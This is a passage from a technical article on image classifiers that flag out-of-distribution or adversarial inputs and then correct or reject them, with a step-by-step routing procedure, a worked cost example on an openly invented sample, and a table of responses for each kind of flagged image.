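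Defences with certified accuracy fit the expected relation more closely. On CIFAR-10, one with a reject option reached 37% certified accuracy against alterations of up to 8/255, and another without one reached 39% at up to 4/255. Rejection still has an advantage, since it tolerates alterations about twice as large at similar accuracy.

Amich and Eshete's system corrects every flagged image, so its results can be compared directly with those of classifiers that never reject. Their ImageNet results correspond to about 65% accuracy against PGD at 8/255. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison had only 30% accuracy at a smaller perturbation, 5/255. The test images differ, but a gap this large is another reason to test the complete filter against stronger attacks.

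The reduction concerns small alterations that leave the right label unchanged, so it has little bearing on natural shifts. A photograph of a deer at dusk, for example, may be far from every clean photograph. For an image from an unknown class, rejection is easier than correction because there is no right label to recover. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which cover a connected part of an image, does not obey it.

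### A routing procedure

An operator can combine the decision rule with these checks as follows:

1. Set $c$ from the costs of errors and rejections, including the reviewer's mistakes.
2. Collect a random sample of flagged images from use. Have people label the originals, and mark unknown classes, pictures with several known objects and images that nobody can recognise.
3. Classify each image before and after correction. Compare the costs of passing, correcting and rejecting all flagged images, and use the cheapest response as the starting point.
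4. Divide the sample by original OOD score and repeat the comparison in each group. If a separate model predicts the kind of shift, divide the sample by its output as well.
5. In groups where correction is cheapest, score the corrected images again. Choose a second threshold on half of the sample, and test the complete procedure on the other half.
6. During use, keep the original image, both scores and both predictions. Show reviewers the original first.
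7. Regularly label a random sample of answered images, including corrected ones. Stop correcting a group if its share of right answers falls below $1-c$.

The following invented sample has 300 flagged images. With $c = 0.3$, correcting a group of images is better than rejecting it only if the classifier then labels more than 70% of them correctly.

| Original score | Images | Unknown classes | Right after correction | Share right | Response |
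|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.70 | 120 | 6 | 97 | 81% | correct |
| 0.70–0.85 | 100 | 15 | 68 | 68% | reject |
| Above 0.85 | 80 | 40 | 24 | 30% | reject |

Correcting all 300 images gives a total loss of 111, and rejecting them all gives 90. Correcting only the first group and rejecting the other 180 images gives 77, of which 23 comes from errors and 54 from rejections. The middle group's accuracy after correction is too close to 70% to decide from 100 images, so a larger sample could change whether that group should be corrected or rejected. The number of groups should also stay small, because a very small group can look suitable for correction by chance.

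The next table gives a response to try first for each kind of image. The operator can often identify the kind of image only in the labelled sample, so the signs of failure are based on results from that sample.

| Kind of image | Starting response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image flagged by mistake | Pass if the classifier is accurate enough, otherwise reject | Correction turns right answers into wrong ones |
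| Known class under a shift the translator has learned | Correct | The share of right answers falls below $1-c$ |
| Known class under noise or pixelation | Correct with a diffusion model if $r$ is high enough | Averaging improves accuracy, but it stays below $1-c$ |
| Known class in fog or with low contrast | Pass or reject unless a suitable translator exists | The fog remains after correction, or accuracy is lower than without it |
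| Unknown class | Reject | The corrected image has a low OOD score and a confident label |
| Several known classes | Reject | An object disappears during correction |
| Adversarial image | Reject, or correct only after testing the complete system | Claimed robustness far exceeds that of the best comparable classifiers |
| Image that people cannot recognise | Reject or take another photograph | The corrected image shows details that the original does not support |
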